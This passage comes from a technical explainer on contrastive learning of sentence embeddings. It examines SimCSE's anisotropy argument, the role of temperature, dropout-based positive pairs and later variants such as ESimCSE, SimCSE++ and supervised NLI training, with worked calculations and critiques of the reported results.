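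For example, with 1,000 sentences and an average cosine of 0.5, $S$ is about 500,000, while $\Lambda$ is at most 1,000. If training lowers the average cosine to 0.01, $S$ is still about 11,000. $S$ drops below 1,000 only if the average cosine between different sentences is negative, and then the theorem no longer applies.

$S$ and $\Lambda$ don't have to fall together. The table shows four ways to arrange 1,000 embeddings.

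| Arrangement | $S$ | $\Lambda$ | $S/m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair has a cosine of 0.7 | 700,300 | 700 | 700 |
| 800 at one point, 200 at another, cosine 0.01 between the points | 683,200 | 800 | 683 |
| 500 at one point, 500 at the opposite point | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Every pair at right angles | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

All the cosines in the top two rows are positive, as the theorem requires. The second arrangement has a lower sum of cosines than the first, but its largest eigenvalue is 800 rather than 700. The third arrangement has a far lower sum and the steepest spectrum possible. Its $\Lambda$ is 1,000 and its $S$ is 0, so the bound can be false when some cosines are negative.

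Gao and colleagues support the assumption of positive cosines with a plot for the sentence pairs in the STS Benchmark. But the theorem requires a positive cosine for every possible pair, and the plot covers only the sentences that the benchmark's compilers paired for rating. The assumption is plausible for untuned BERT, whose embeddings share a large offset, but it becomes less plausible as training removes that offset.

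The Jensen step is also loose for a finite set, because the inner sum compares each sentence with itself. That comparison alone contributes $e^{1/\tau}$, so the negative term can't fall below $1/\tau-\log m$. The resulting upper bound on the average cosine therefore can't fall below $1-\tau\log m$. At a temperature of 0.05, this is 0.65 for 1,000 sentences and 0.31 for a million. The average cosine may be much lower, but this inequality can't show that.

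The average cosine gives only a lower bound on $\Lambda$. For any symmetric matrix $G$ and any non-zero vector $x$, the largest eigenvalue is at least $x^\top Gx/x^\top x$. If every entry of $x$ is 1, this ratio is $S/m$, the last column of the table. With 1,000 sentences and an average cosine of 0.5, $\Lambda$ is at least 500, so a single direction accounts for at least half of the total. A low average cosine is therefore necessary for a flat spectrum but not sufficient.

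$S/m$ is also $m$ times the squared length of the mean embedding, so the lower bound depends only on the common offset. Once the offset is gone, the average cosine gives no further information about the spectrum. Wang and Isola noted, when choosing their uniformity metric, that any distribution with a mean of zero minimises the average dot product.

In *KaLM*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned large language models on knowledge graphs, which store facts as pairs of entities joined by a relation. They used Jensen's inequality in the same way to derive the same bound, but they define anisotropy as the average cosine and draw no conclusion about the spectrum. Their theorem is therefore correct, although it is as loose as the first step in SimCSE.

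Their measurements are better evidence than the theorem. They trained Llama-2-7B with a contrastive loss and a language-modelling loss, using facts from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. On unrelated text from Wikipedia, the average cosine between sentences fell from 0.83 to 0.21, with a rapid drop in the first few epochs. One direction must therefore have accounted for at least 83 percent of the uncentred total before training, while the guaranteed minimum afterwards is 21 percent. The spectrum could be much flatter after training, but the average cosine can't show whether it is.

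### What does flatten the spectrum

Jensen's inequality keeps only the average of the cosines and discards how much they vary. To see the effect on the spectrum, we can expand the negative term one step further. For a fixed embedding $h$ and the embedding $g$ of a random sentence,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_g\big[e^{h\cdot g/\tau}\big]\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}_g[h\cdot g]}{\tau}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}_g(h\cdot g)}{2\tau^2}$$

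Let $\mu$ be the mean embedding and $C$ the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Then the mean of $h\cdot g$ is $h\cdot\mu$, and its variance is $h^\top Ch$. Averaging over $h$ as well, and using the fact that $\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]=C+\mu\mu^\top$, gives

$$\text{negative term}\approx\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\tau}+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\Big(\sum_k\lambda_k^2+\mu^\top C\mu\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $C$, which are the variances along the principal axes.

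The part divided by $\tau$ is the average cosine, and lowering it shrinks the common offset. The sum of squared eigenvalues favours a flat spectrum. Because every embedding has length 1, the eigenvalues add up to $1-\|\mu\|^2$. This total is fixed for a given offset, so the sum of squares is smallest when the eigenvalues are all equal. The remaining part, $\mu^\top C\mu$, penalises variance in the direction of the offset and disappears when the offset does.

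With no offset, the expression reduces to $1/(2\tau^2k)$, where $k$ is the effective number of dimensions from IsoScore. At a temperature of 0.2 this is $12.5/k$, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first hundred or so effective dimensions, as with the uniformity metric.

For an untuned encoder, the offset contributes far more to the negative term than the variances do. Khreis, Nasr and Hilal (2026) embedded the descriptions of 512 university engineering courses with BERT in *Isotropy-Optimized Contrastive Learning for Semantic Course Recommendation*. The cosine between random pairs averaged 0.818, with a standard deviation of 0.054. At a temperature of 0.05, the offset contributes 16.4 to the negative term, and everything in the large brackets contributes at most 0.6. Early in training, almost all the possible improvement therefore comes from reducing the offset.

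Contrastive training need not flatten the spectrum at every step, because the variances can become more uneven if this brings partners closer together or removes more of the offset. But the spectrum is flat at the optimum, since by the limit theorem the negative term is minimised by a uniform distribution over the sphere, which has a flat spectrum. Gao and colleagues' conclusion is therefore right for an encoder that can reach that optimum, but not for the reason they give.

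The sum of squared eigenvalues also appears in work on images. When the mean is zero, it equals the variance of the cosines between random pairs, so the penalty that Lee and colleagues placed on the variance of negative similarities acts on nearly the same quantity. Ochieng (2025), in *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning*, uses its inverse, an effective rank calculated without centring, to choose training batches. Selecting images that raise this rank, and so make the batch's spectrum more even, cut the time needed to reach 67.5 percent accuracy on a 100-class dataset by about 15 percent compared with random batches, but final accuracy was the same.

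The expansion becomes unreliable when the cosines around a sentence vary by more than the temperature, especially if a few neighbours are much closer than the rest. Suppose one in every 1,000 sentences has a cosine of 0.9 with a given sentence, and the rest have a cosine of 0. At a temperature of 0.05, the expansion gives 0.18 for the given sentence's negative term, but the exact value is 11.1, nearly all of it due to the near-duplicates. They dominate the loss even though they hardly affect the variance of the cosines, and therefore the spectrum.

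### What the temperature changes

At a very high temperature, the negative term for each sentence, multiplied by $\tau$, approaches the sentence's average cosine with all the others, so the loss depends mostly on the common offset. As the temperature falls, the variance of those cosines also matters, and its weight relative to the average grows in proportion to $1/\tau$. The loss then also depends on how evenly variance is spread across directions. At a very low temperature, the scaled term approaches the cosine of the closest neighbour, so the loss depends mostly on the nearest neighbours.

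The gradient changes in the same way, because the temperature also sets the softmax probabilities that weight the negatives. The table below shows the effect in the earlier example of the dog on the beach. The last column assumes a batch of 64 in which all the negatives have the same cosine. It shows how much higher the partner's cosine must be for the loss to fall to 0.003, at which point the sentence contributes almost nothing to training.

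| Temperature | Closest negative's share of the push | Lead needed by the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 2 |
| 1 | 39% | 10 |

Two cosines can differ by at most 2, and the embeddings in a batch can't all be opposite one another, which limits how far the positive pair's cosine can exceed the negatives'. At temperatures of 0.2 and above, this limit means the push on the negatives never fades, so training keeps spreading the embeddings. At 0.01, the push nearly vanishes once the positive pair's cosine is 0.1 higher than the negatives', so training can nearly stop while all the embeddings still lie in a fairly narrow cone.

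But dividing by a smaller temperature also makes the gradient larger. In simulations with fixed cosines, Ochieng found that the squared gradient grew almost exactly in proportion to $1/\tau^2$ as the temperature fell from 0.2 to 0.04. Once the temperature is low enough for the partner to receive nearly all the probability, however, the gradient shrinks towards zero.

Khreis and colleagues provide a small test of these predictions. They trained BERT at three temperatures to match students' statements of interest with suitable courses. The hit rate is the share of test statements for which the recommendations included a correct course. Mean reciprocal rank is higher when the correct course is nearer the top of the list.

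| | Untuned BERT | $\tau=0.2$ | $\tau=0.05$ | $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.818 | 0.016 | 0.115 | 0.469 |
| Standard deviation of cosines | 0.054 | 0.271 | 0.19 | 0.135 |
| IsoScore | 0.818 (probably an error) | 0.031 | 0.065 | 0.082 |
| Hit rate | 0.033 | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.014 | 0.658 | 0.733 | 0.760 |

The average cosine was lowest at the highest temperature, as expected. The cosines also varied most at that temperature, which fits the expansion, because the offset had almost disappeared but the remaining variance was concentrated in few directions. The IsoScores of the trained models correspond to about 9, 18 and 22 effective dimensions out of 256. By this measure, the model with by far the largest offset had the flattest spectrum around its mean.

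Among the trained models, the one with the lowest average cosine did worst on every measure, and the one with the highest did best. Khreis and colleagues describe 0.05 as the best temperature overall, but in their results 0.01 did better by a tiny margin. They tested on 120 of their 600 statements, so the hit rates of 0.925 for 0.01 and 0.917 for 0.05 mean 111 and 110 correct. The gap to the model trained at 0.2, which got 100 right, is more substantial.

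There are other reasons for caution. The statements were synthetic, and the training loss included an extra term that encouraged a mean of zero and equal variance in each dimension, so the geometry is not due to the contrastive loss alone. The IsoScore for untuned BERT matches its average cosine to three decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake, and it contradicts the statement in the text that training raised the IsoScore. Recommendations did improve as IsoScore rose across the three trained models, but this may be because lower temperatures also put more weight on the nearest negatives.

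Gao and colleagues tried a wider range of temperatures and scored the models on the development set of the STS Benchmark.

| Temperature | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS Benchmark score | 84.9 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 82.0 | 64.0 |

The best score matches that of the model trained on labelled pairs, so these runs were probably all supervised. Using plain dot products instead of cosines, with no temperature, gave a score of 85.9. Setting the temperature too high hurts performance far more than setting it too low. Raising it from 0.05 to 1 lowers the score by 22 points, while reducing it to 0.001 lowers the score by 1.3.

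This is hard to explain if the benefit comes from spreading out the whole set of embeddings. At a temperature of 1, the expansion is accurate, and the negative term is little more than the average cosine plus a mild penalty on uneven variances. The loss rewards a small offset most directly at this temperature, yet the score was the lowest by a wide margin. At 0.001, a lead of about a hundredth is enough to make the loss negligible, so there is little pressure to spread the embeddings out, and the model still scored 84.9. However, the ablation reports only scores. Without average cosines or spectra for the five models, we can't confirm that their geometry changed as the formula predicts.

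Search models also work better at low temperatures. *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025) compares temperatures of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for two training losses and two ways of choosing negatives. Reranking, in which the model sorts a short list of candidate documents, got worse with each increase in temperature in all four combinations. Retrieval from the full collection got much worse between 0.1 and 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.7 the retrieval results were mixed, with a partial recovery for the standard contrastive loss with negatives from the same batch.

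### Spectra measured after training

Gao and colleagues' proof has weaknesses, but they did observe a flatter spectrum after contrastive training, with and without labelled data. They plotted the singular values as fractions of the largest, so each curve starts at 1.

Dividing by the largest singular value makes these curves hard to interpret if the mean is still included, and Gao and colleagues don't mention subtracting it. If embeddings consist of a common offset plus deviations spread evenly over 768 dimensions, and their average cosine is 0.8, the largest singular value belongs to the offset and each of the others is about 0.018 times its size. If training lowers the average cosine to 0.3 and changes nothing else, that ratio rises to about 0.055. The plotted curve would be about three times as high after its first point, even though the variance around the mean was spread evenly both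 before and after training. The flattening that Gao and colleagues observed could therefore come from a smaller offset, a more even use of dimensions, or both.

Gao and colleagues also plotted the spectra of BERT-flow and BERT-whitening, two post-processing methods that transform untuned BERT's embeddings to make them isotropic. Both produced flatter curves than SimCSE, yet their average STS scores were about 10 points lower than unsupervised SimCSE's. The researchers' explanation is that post-processing aims only at isotropy, while contrastive training also draws positive pairs together, which they call "the key to the success of SimCSE".

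## Dropout as the source of positive pairs

Unsupervised SimCSE makes a positive pair by encoding the same sentence twice with different dropout, which is random noise inside the network. The pair contains no information about paraphrases, because both copies are the same text. When Gao and colleagues removed the difference in dropout between the two copies, training still spread the embeddings out, but the STS scores were much lower.

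### Two masks for one sentence

Dropout is a standard way to reduce overfitting. During training it sets a random selection of the values inside the network to zero and scales up the rest, so the network can't rely too much on any one of them. The selection is called a mask. BERT uses dropout in its fully connected layers and on its attention weights, with a 10 percent chance of zeroing each value. Users switch dropout off after training, so a trained encoder always gives a sentence the same embedding.

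Each training step runs a batch of 64 sentences through BERT twice. The dropout masks differ between runs, so each sentence gets two slightly different embeddings, which form its positive pair. The other 63 sentences serve as negatives, and the temperature is 0.05. The method needs no dropout beyond what BERT already has.

Gao and colleagues trained BERT-base this way on one million random sentences from English Wikipedia, in a single pass of about 15,600 steps. They used the first-token vector, with an extra layer on top only during training. The model averaged 76.25 on the seven STS tests, 4.2 points higher than the best earlier unsupervised method they evaluated. It also beat the 74.89 of Sentence-BERT, which Reimers and Gurevych had trained on labelled sentence pairs.

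The method still uses some human ratings. Gao and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate by the score on the STS Benchmark's development set, a separate set of 1,500 rated sentence pairs. They also measured this score every 250 training steps and kept the version of the model that scored highest.

### Other ways to make the pair

They used the same development set to compare dropout with other sources of positive pairs. Dropout stayed on in all these runs unless otherwise noted in the table.

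| Partner of the sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, different mask (SimCSE) | 82.5 |
| Same sentence with 10 percent cropped | 77.8 |
| Same sentence with a synonym substituted | 77.4 |
| Same sentence with one word deleted | 75.9 |
| Same sentence with one word deleted, no dropout | 74.2 |
| Same sentence, no dropout | 71.1 |
| One of the next three sentences | 67.4 |
| The next sentence | 67.1 |
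| Same sentence with 15 percent of words replaced by BERT | 62.2 |
| Same sentence, same mask | 43.6 |

Every change to the wording lowered the score, and larger changes lowered it more. Cropping 30 percent instead of 10 percent reduced the score to 63.6. Deleting a word such as "not" can change a sentence's meaning, and the loss then trains the encoder to ignore that word. The runs used the batch size and learning rate that suited SimCSE, which may have lowered the alternatives' scores, but probably not by 5 points or more.

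The dropout rate also matters. A rate of 0.01 gave a score of 72.6, hardly better than no dropout, and 0.05 gave 81.1. The score peaked at BERT's default of 0.1, then fell to 80.5 at 0.2 and 71.0 at 0.5.

Some earlier methods used two separate encoders, one for each member of the pair. Using two encoders instead of one helped slightly when the pairs were neighbouring sentences, raising the score for the next sentence from 67.1 to 68.9. It lowered the score from 75.9 to 73.1 when the pairs were made by deleting words, and from 82.5 to 80.7 for SimCSE.

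### Training with a push and no pull

Without dropout, the two copies of a sentence have identical embeddings, and their cosine is 1 whatever the network does. The pull towards the partner disappears, and the contrastive loss reduces to

$$\ell_i=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{(h_i\cdot h_j-1)/\tau}\Big)$$

Only moving the sentence embeddings away from one another can lower this loss, so the run without dropout is close to a pure test of spreading. At a temperature of 0.05, however, most of the repulsion is still between each sentence and its nearest neighbours.

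Gao and colleagues tracked alignment and uniformity every 10 steps for four of the models: SimCSE and the versions with no dropout, a shared mask and a deleted word. They measured alignment on pairs from the STS Benchmark that annotators had rated above 4 out of 5, which differ in wording but have nearly the same meaning. The training pairs were unsuitable for this because in two of the runs they are perfectly aligned by construction.

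All four models started from pretrained BERT, which has good alignment but poor uniformity, and training greatly improved uniformity in all of them. Alignment stayed roughly steady in SimCSE but got drastically worse in the two runs with identical copies, so training in those runs pushed paraphrases apart along with everything else. Deleting a word improved alignment but improved uniformity less than SimCSE did.

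Uniformity improved in both runs with identical copies, yet they scored 71.1 and 43.6, so spreading the embeddings was not enough to reach 82.5. The experiment doesn't show that spreading is unnecessary, because every run included it. The result for the model with a deleted word hints that spreading does matter, since that model improved in alignment but spread its embeddings less than SimCSE and scored lower.

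Spreading the embeddings out may also have helped by itself. SimCSE without dropout scores 71.1 on the STS Benchmark's development set, while untuned BERT scores 53.87 on the test set. The development set seems to be easier, as SimCSE with dropout scores 82.5 on it and 76.85 on the test set. Even allowing for that, training without dropout probably improves on untuned BERT by about 10 points. If Gao and colleagues kept the best checkpoint here too, the 71.1 may come from early in training, before alignment had deteriorated much.

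They don't explain why a shared mask is so much worse than no dropout. A likely reason is that the mask makes the partner easy to recognise. Both copies of a sentence have the same mask, and if the program draws a separate mask for each sentence, none of the negatives share it. The encoder can then lower the loss by making its output depend more on the mask, which has nothing to do with meaning.

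It is also uncertain why independent masks keep the embeddings of paraphrases close together. Perhaps a mask changes the network's internal values in much the same way as a small change of wording does. An encoder that learns to give nearly the same output under different masks would then also give similar outputs for paraphrases.

### Noise at the input

Yan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ConSERT*, applied the noise at BERT's input and removed the dropout inside the network. They altered the token vectors before the first layer in one of four ways:

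- shuffling the position numbers, so that BERT receives the same tokens in a different order
- cutoff, which erases whole tokens or the same dimension in every token vector
- dropout, which zeroes individual entries with a probability of 0.2
- adversarial noise, a small change in the direction that most increases a supervised loss, and so usable only with labelled data

After contrastive training without labels, BERT-base scored 72.74 on the seven tests, up from 53.86. Yan and colleagues got comparable results with only 1,000 training texts.

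SimCSE scored 3.5 points higher than ConSERT, even though ConSERT trained on the unlabelled sentences of the STS datasets. This doesn't prove that noise inside the network is better than noise at the input, because the two methods also differ in pooling, learning rate and temperature (0.05 for SimCSE, 0.1 for ConSERT).

### Sentence length as a shortcut

Two copies of a sentence always have the same length, while most negatives have a different one. BERT gives each token a position, so its embeddings can carry information about length. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) argued in *ESimCSE* that SimCSE therefore learns to treat sentences of equal length as similar. With both scores on a scale of 0 to 100, the model's cosine similarity exceeded the human rating by an average of 18.18 for pairs whose lengths differed by at most three words and 16.34 for the others.

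ESimCSE repeats some randomly chosen word pieces in one of the two copies of a sentence, which changes its length but hardly its meaning. It also keeps a queue of embeddings from recent batches to use as extra negatives. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes them with dropout switched off. The average STS score rose from 76.25 to 78.27 for BERT-base, and by 0.6 to 0.9 points for three other encoders. On the development set, repetition alone added 1.64 points, the queue alone 1.53, and both together 2.40.

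The evidence that repetition works by removing a length bias is weaker than it appears. Wu and colleagues report that the average gap fell from 1.84 with SimCSE to 0.71 with ESimCSE, but positive and negative gaps cancel in these averages. SimCSE has a gap of over 7 points on the 2013 and 2014 tests, close to zero on several others, and −4.8 on the 2016 test. ESimCSE has a gap of 7.0 on the 2014 test and −5.4 on the 2016 test. The average absolute gap is 3.2 points for both models.

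Wu and colleagues also tried grouping sentences of similar length into the same batch, which should prevent the model from using length to identify a sentence's positive pair. The scores ranged from 81.92 to 83.00, compared with 82.45 for the published SimCSE model. But the grouping can't have controlled length very well, because the longest group contained every sentence above a limit between three and eight words, and most Wikipedia sentences are probably longer than that.

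Repetition may help for some other reason, such as making the two copies differ more without changing what they mean. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The development scores were 83.03, 84.85 and 82.66 with queues of 2, 2.5 and 3 times the batch size. A peak this narrow has no obvious cause, so single runs may well differ by a point or two by chance.

The copies share the same words as well as the same length, so the encoder can find the partner without attending to the words that decide the meaning. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Adaptive Reconstruction with Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Embeddings*, give an example in which SimCSE misjudges two sentences whose main difference is "east" versus "west". They added a network that reconstructs every token vector from the sentence embedding, with less weight on frequent tokens. This raised RoBERTa-base's score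 from 76.57 to 78.09, but RoBERTa-large's only from 78.90 to 79.13.

### Similar sentences as negatives

The loss treats every other sentence in the batch as a negative, even a sentence with the same meaning, which is called a false negative. The closest negatives get most of the push, so even one false negative can do a lot of harm. If the batch with the dog on the beach also contained "A dog is running by the sea", that sentence would probably get nearly all of the push.

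Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothed Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Embedding*, suspected that false negatives are why larger batches can lower SimCSE's scores. They drew random batches of different sizes and found that the four highest cosines between different sentences rose with batch size. That would happen with any collection of sentences, since more draws produce higher maxima, and it doesn't show how many of the close sentences are paraphrases.

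Gao and colleagues tried batch sizes from 64 to 512 and found that the size made little difference if they adjusted the learning rate to match. The best size was 64 for BERT-base and 512 for RoBERTa-base. False negatives therefore don't seem to be a serious problem at these sizes, at least with random sentences from Wikipedia. They could well be one in a collection with many near-duplicates, such as customer questions about one product.

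As a remedy, Wu and colleagues kept the batch at 64 and added 192 vectors of random noise as negatives. BERT-base's average rose from 76.25 to 77.63. According to the loss formula, however, the noise should have almost no effect. A random vector in 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any embedding, so its cosine is close to 0. At a temperature of 0.05, the 192 vectors together add about 250 to the denominator of the softmax. One ordinary negative with a cosine of 0.3 adds about 400, and a positive pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds about 66 million.

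The gain of 1.4 points is therefore more likely due to chance or a small difference in the set-up. Six runs with between 32 and 512 noise vectors scored 76.81 to 77.63, and one with 1,024 scored 75.57. This also suggests that improvements of about a point over the published 76.25 mean little unless researchers average several runs.

### Noise in the negatives

Dropout changes the embeddings of the negatives as well as those of the positive pair. *SimCSE++* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2023) separated the two effects by changing the amount of noise only where the loss compares positive pairs, or only where it compares negative pairs. It reduced the noise by averaging the embeddings from 10 dropout masks, which cuts the variance to a tenth, and increased it by adding random Gaussian noise.

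| Average on seven STS tests | Less noise | Unchanged | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| In positive pairs | 65.55 | 76.25 | 75.25 |
| In negative pairs | 77.06 | 76.25 | 74.53 |

The 0.8-point improvement from cleaner negatives is small enough to be due to chance, but the 1.7-point drop with noisier negatives also suggests that noise in the negatives hurts performance. Xu and colleagues recommend turning dropout off for the negatives, which takes much less computation than averaging 10 passes. ESimCSE already does this for the extra negatives in its queue, which may explain part of the queue's benefit.

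The 10.7-point loss from reducing the noise in positive pairs is far too large to be chance. It also confirms SimCSE's result more cleanly, because the negatives kept their usual dropout. With a tenth of the noise variance left, the two copies of a sentence are nearly identical and the pull between them is weak, but the model still scored about 9 points above untuned BERT's 56.70. As in the run without dropout, pushing sentences apart seems to provide a substantial part of the gain, perhaps nearly half, and the noisy positive pairs provide the rest.

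Xu and colleagues also tested whether SimCSE benefits from using its dimensions more evenly. When they added the Barlow Twins penalty on correlated dimensions, the average fell from 76.25 to 64.05. They attribute this to the batch size, since 64 sentences can't produce 768 uncorrelated dimensions. Adding 704 random vectors to each batch to remove this limit brought the score back to 76.08, but the vectors might simply have diluted the penalty until it had little effect on the real embeddings. Neither score beat plain SimCSE. A different loss that contrasts dimensions with one another did help, and combining it with noise-free negatives raised the average by about 1.8 points.

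### Dropout compared with text crops

The most thorough re-examination of dropout pairs so far is González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak's *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025). They trained three encoders of BERT-base size for one pass over 24,347 abstracts from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. To make a positive pair by cropping, they took two passages from the same abstract, each two sentences long. To make one by dropout, they encoded one such passage twice. Both methods used the same loss, a batch size of 64 and a temperature of 0.05.

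The models were evaluated on 19 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which includes search, clustering and classification as well as semantic textual similarity (STS). The overall score is the average over five types of task, and the STS score covers only three of the usual seven tests.

| Encoder | Measure | Untuned | Dropout | Crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | Overall | 38.9 | 46.9 | 51.8 |
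| MPNet | STS | 52.0 | 65.9 | 73.4 |
| BERT | Overall | 43.4 | 45.2 | 50.2 |
| BERT | STS | 57.1 | 59.4 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | Overall | 38.4 | 48.0 | 49.1 |
| RoBERTa | STS | 59.3 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

Crops did better than dropout for every encoder, though for RoBERTa the difference on STS was negligible. González-Márquez and colleagues say this contradicts SimCSE's finding that cropping is worse than dropout. But the two kinds of crop are hardly comparable. Gao and colleagues removed part of a single sentence, whereas these crops are separate passages on the same subject. They are more like the neighbouring sentences that scored under 70 in SimCSE, but longer passages from a tightly focused abstract may make better positive pairs than consecutive sentences from Wikipedia.

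The small gain for BERT is harder to reconcile with SimCSE's results. Dropout pairs raised BERT's STS score by only 2.3 points here, while the published SimCSE model averages 79.5 on the same three tests, well above all the models trained on crops. González-Márquez and colleagues suggest that SimCSE's high STS scores may depend on choices other than dropout. They trained on about a fortieth as much text, from a specialised field, and averaged the token vectors instead of using the first token. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they did not select checkpoints by an STS score. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

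On search, clustering and reranking, the models trained on crops did better than the published SimCSE model despite their much smaller training set. For these tasks, a positive example that shares a sentence's topic but not its wording seems more useful than an exact copy.

Another of their experiments suggests that contrastive training mostly makes better use of what the pretrained network already contains. Training MPNet on crops of Reddit posts improved the classification of ICLR abstracts by 14.7 percentage points, and training on the abstracts themselves added only another 5.3. Most of the improvement came within 100 batches. We would expect such a quick and general effect if training removed a common offset, but González-Márquez and colleagues didn't measure isotropy, and other general changes to the network could explain the effect equally well.

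### Dropout pairs in large language models

Researchers still use dropout pairs. LLM2Vec, a 2024 method for turning text-generating models into encoders, uses them, and *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) applies them to texts in ancient languages. The 2026 paper also trains models with TSDAE, which compresses a sentence into one vector and reconstructs the words from it, but notes that this objective does not directly constrain the cosines between embeddings.

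Dropout pairs are less convenient with large language models. Some, such as Llama 2, have no dropout, so two passes give identical embeddings unless the user adds it. Encoding every sentence twice is also slow. In *CSE-SFP*, Zhang, Song and Li (2025) found that SimCSE training on a million sentences took 293 minutes with Mistral-7B, which has over 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base.

Their alternative gets both embeddings from one pass. It puts the sentence inside a two-part prompt and uses the vector of the last token in each part as an embedding. In these models a token can attend only to what comes before it, so the first embedding depends on the sentence and the first part of the prompt, while the second also depends on the rest. The two embeddings therefore represent the same sentence differently without random noise. The method cut training time to 190 minutes, and Zhang and colleagues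 report better embeddings than with dropout pairs.

A language model can instead write the second sentence of each positive pair. *SynCSE*, a 2023 method that *Refining Sentence Embedding Model through Ranking Sentences Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes as representative, uses ChatGPT to generate a positive and a hard negative for each sentence. The two sentences in a positive pair can then differ in wording and length, which removes the shortcuts that come with identical copies. But the quality of the pairs depends on the model that writes them.

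## Supervised pairs and hard negatives

Years before ChatGPT, annotators were writing pairs like these by hand for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Gao and colleagues trained a supervised version of SimCSE on NLI data, and BERT-base's average score on the seven STS tests rose from 76.25 to 81.57. The labels clearly help to rank sentence pairs, but it is much less clear that they spread the embeddings further. In one experiment on large language models, supervised training made word vectors more anisotropic.

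### Triples from inference data

The data come from two English collections, SNLI and MNLI. An annotator saw a sentence, the premise, and wrote three new ones: one that is definitely true if the premise is (an entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that is definitely false (a contradiction). For "A dog runs along the beach", the entailment might be "An animal is outdoors" and the contradiction "The dog is asleep on the beach".

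Reimers and Gurevych had already trained Sentence-BERT on this data, as a classifier that takes two sentence vectors and predicts which of the three relations holds. Cosine similarity plays no part in that objective. Gao and colleagues put the sentences straight into the contrastive loss. The entailment is the premise's positive partner, and the contradiction is a hard negative, meaning a negative that resembles the sentence but differs in meaning. This gave them about 314,000 triples and the loss

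$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{h_i\cdot h_i'/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(e^{h_i\cdot h_j'/\tau}+e^{h_i\cdot h_j^-/\tau}\right)}$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding of premise $i$, $h_i'$ that of its entailment and $h_i^-$ that of its contradiction. The sum also includes the contradictions of the other premises, so in a batch of 512, the size they used for BERT-base, each premise has 1,024 candidates.

To compute the loss for one triple, suppose the batch has only one other premise, "A man swims in the sea". The cosines are invented, and the temperature is 0.05.

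| Candidate | Cosine | Cosine / 0.05 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its entailment, "An animal is outdoors" | 0.7 | 14 | 0.119 |
| Its contradiction, "The dog is asleep on the beach" | 0.8 | 16 | 0.879 |
| The other entailment, "A person is in the water" | 0.5 | 10 | 0.002 |
| The other contradiction, "A man is cooking dinner" | 0.3 | 6 | 0.00004 |

The contradiction starts out closer to the premise than the entailment does because it repeats "dog" and "beach". The loss is $-\log 0.119$, or 2.13. If we remove both contradictions, the entailment gets a probability of 0.982 and the loss is only 0.02, so the encoder would learn almost nothing from this premise, even though it ranks the two sentences in the wrong order. With the contradictions included, the loss stays substantial until the entailment is closer by a clear margin. It falls to 0.005 once the entailment's cosine is 0.8 and the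 contradiction's is 0.5.

Gao and colleagues also tried giving each premise's own contradiction more or less weight in the sum. On the STS Benchmark's development set, weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 gave scores of 86.1, 86.2 and 86.2. The scores changed so little because, at this temperature, doubling the weight has the same effect as raising the contradiction's cosine by only 0.035.

### Which pairs make good positives

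Before adding hard negatives, SimCSE compared several sources of positive pairs on the same development set. All runs used BERT-base and the settings of the final model. The third column shows the scores with 134,000 pairs from each source.

| Positive pairs | Pairs available | Equal size | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI entailments | 314,000 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| NLI neutral pairs | 314,000 | 82.6 | 82.9 |
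| All three NLI relations | 942,000 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| Duplicate questions from Quora | 134,000 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Two captions of one photograph | 318,000 | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| Back-translated paraphrases (ParaNMT) | 5 million | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| NLI contradictions | 314,000 | 77.5 | 77.6 |

Entailment pairs also give better results when the datasets are the same size, so quantity doesn't explain their advantage. ParaNMT, whose paraphrases come from machine translation, gave slightly worse results with 5 million pairs than with 134,000.

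Gao and colleagues offer two explanations: people wrote the NLI sentences, and entailment pairs tend to share fewer words. They measured word overlap at 39 percent for entailment pairs, 55 percent for ParaNMT and 60 percent for Quora. Low overlap should help by keeping the model from relying on shared words, but it can't be the main factor. Quora's pairs overlap more than ParaNMT's but score higher, and dropout pairs, which overlap completely, scored 82.5, higher than both.

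The quality of the training data seems to matter more than the quantity. *Non-Linguistic Supervision for Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2022) concludes that supervised SimCSE depends heavily on good NLI data. In its experiments, supervised SimCSE needed only about 30,000 NLI examples to match VisualCSE, which learns from images instead of sentence labels.

The most surprising score in the table is the 77.6 for contradictions, because that run pulls every premise towards a sentence that can't be true if the premise is. SimCSE without dropout, which has no pull, scored 71.1, though on different text. A likely reason is that STS ratings are graded. Two sentences about the same dog on the same beach get a middling rating even if one denies the other, so a partner that only shares the subject is still useful for training. A good part of the STS gain therefore doesn't require partners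 with the same meaning.

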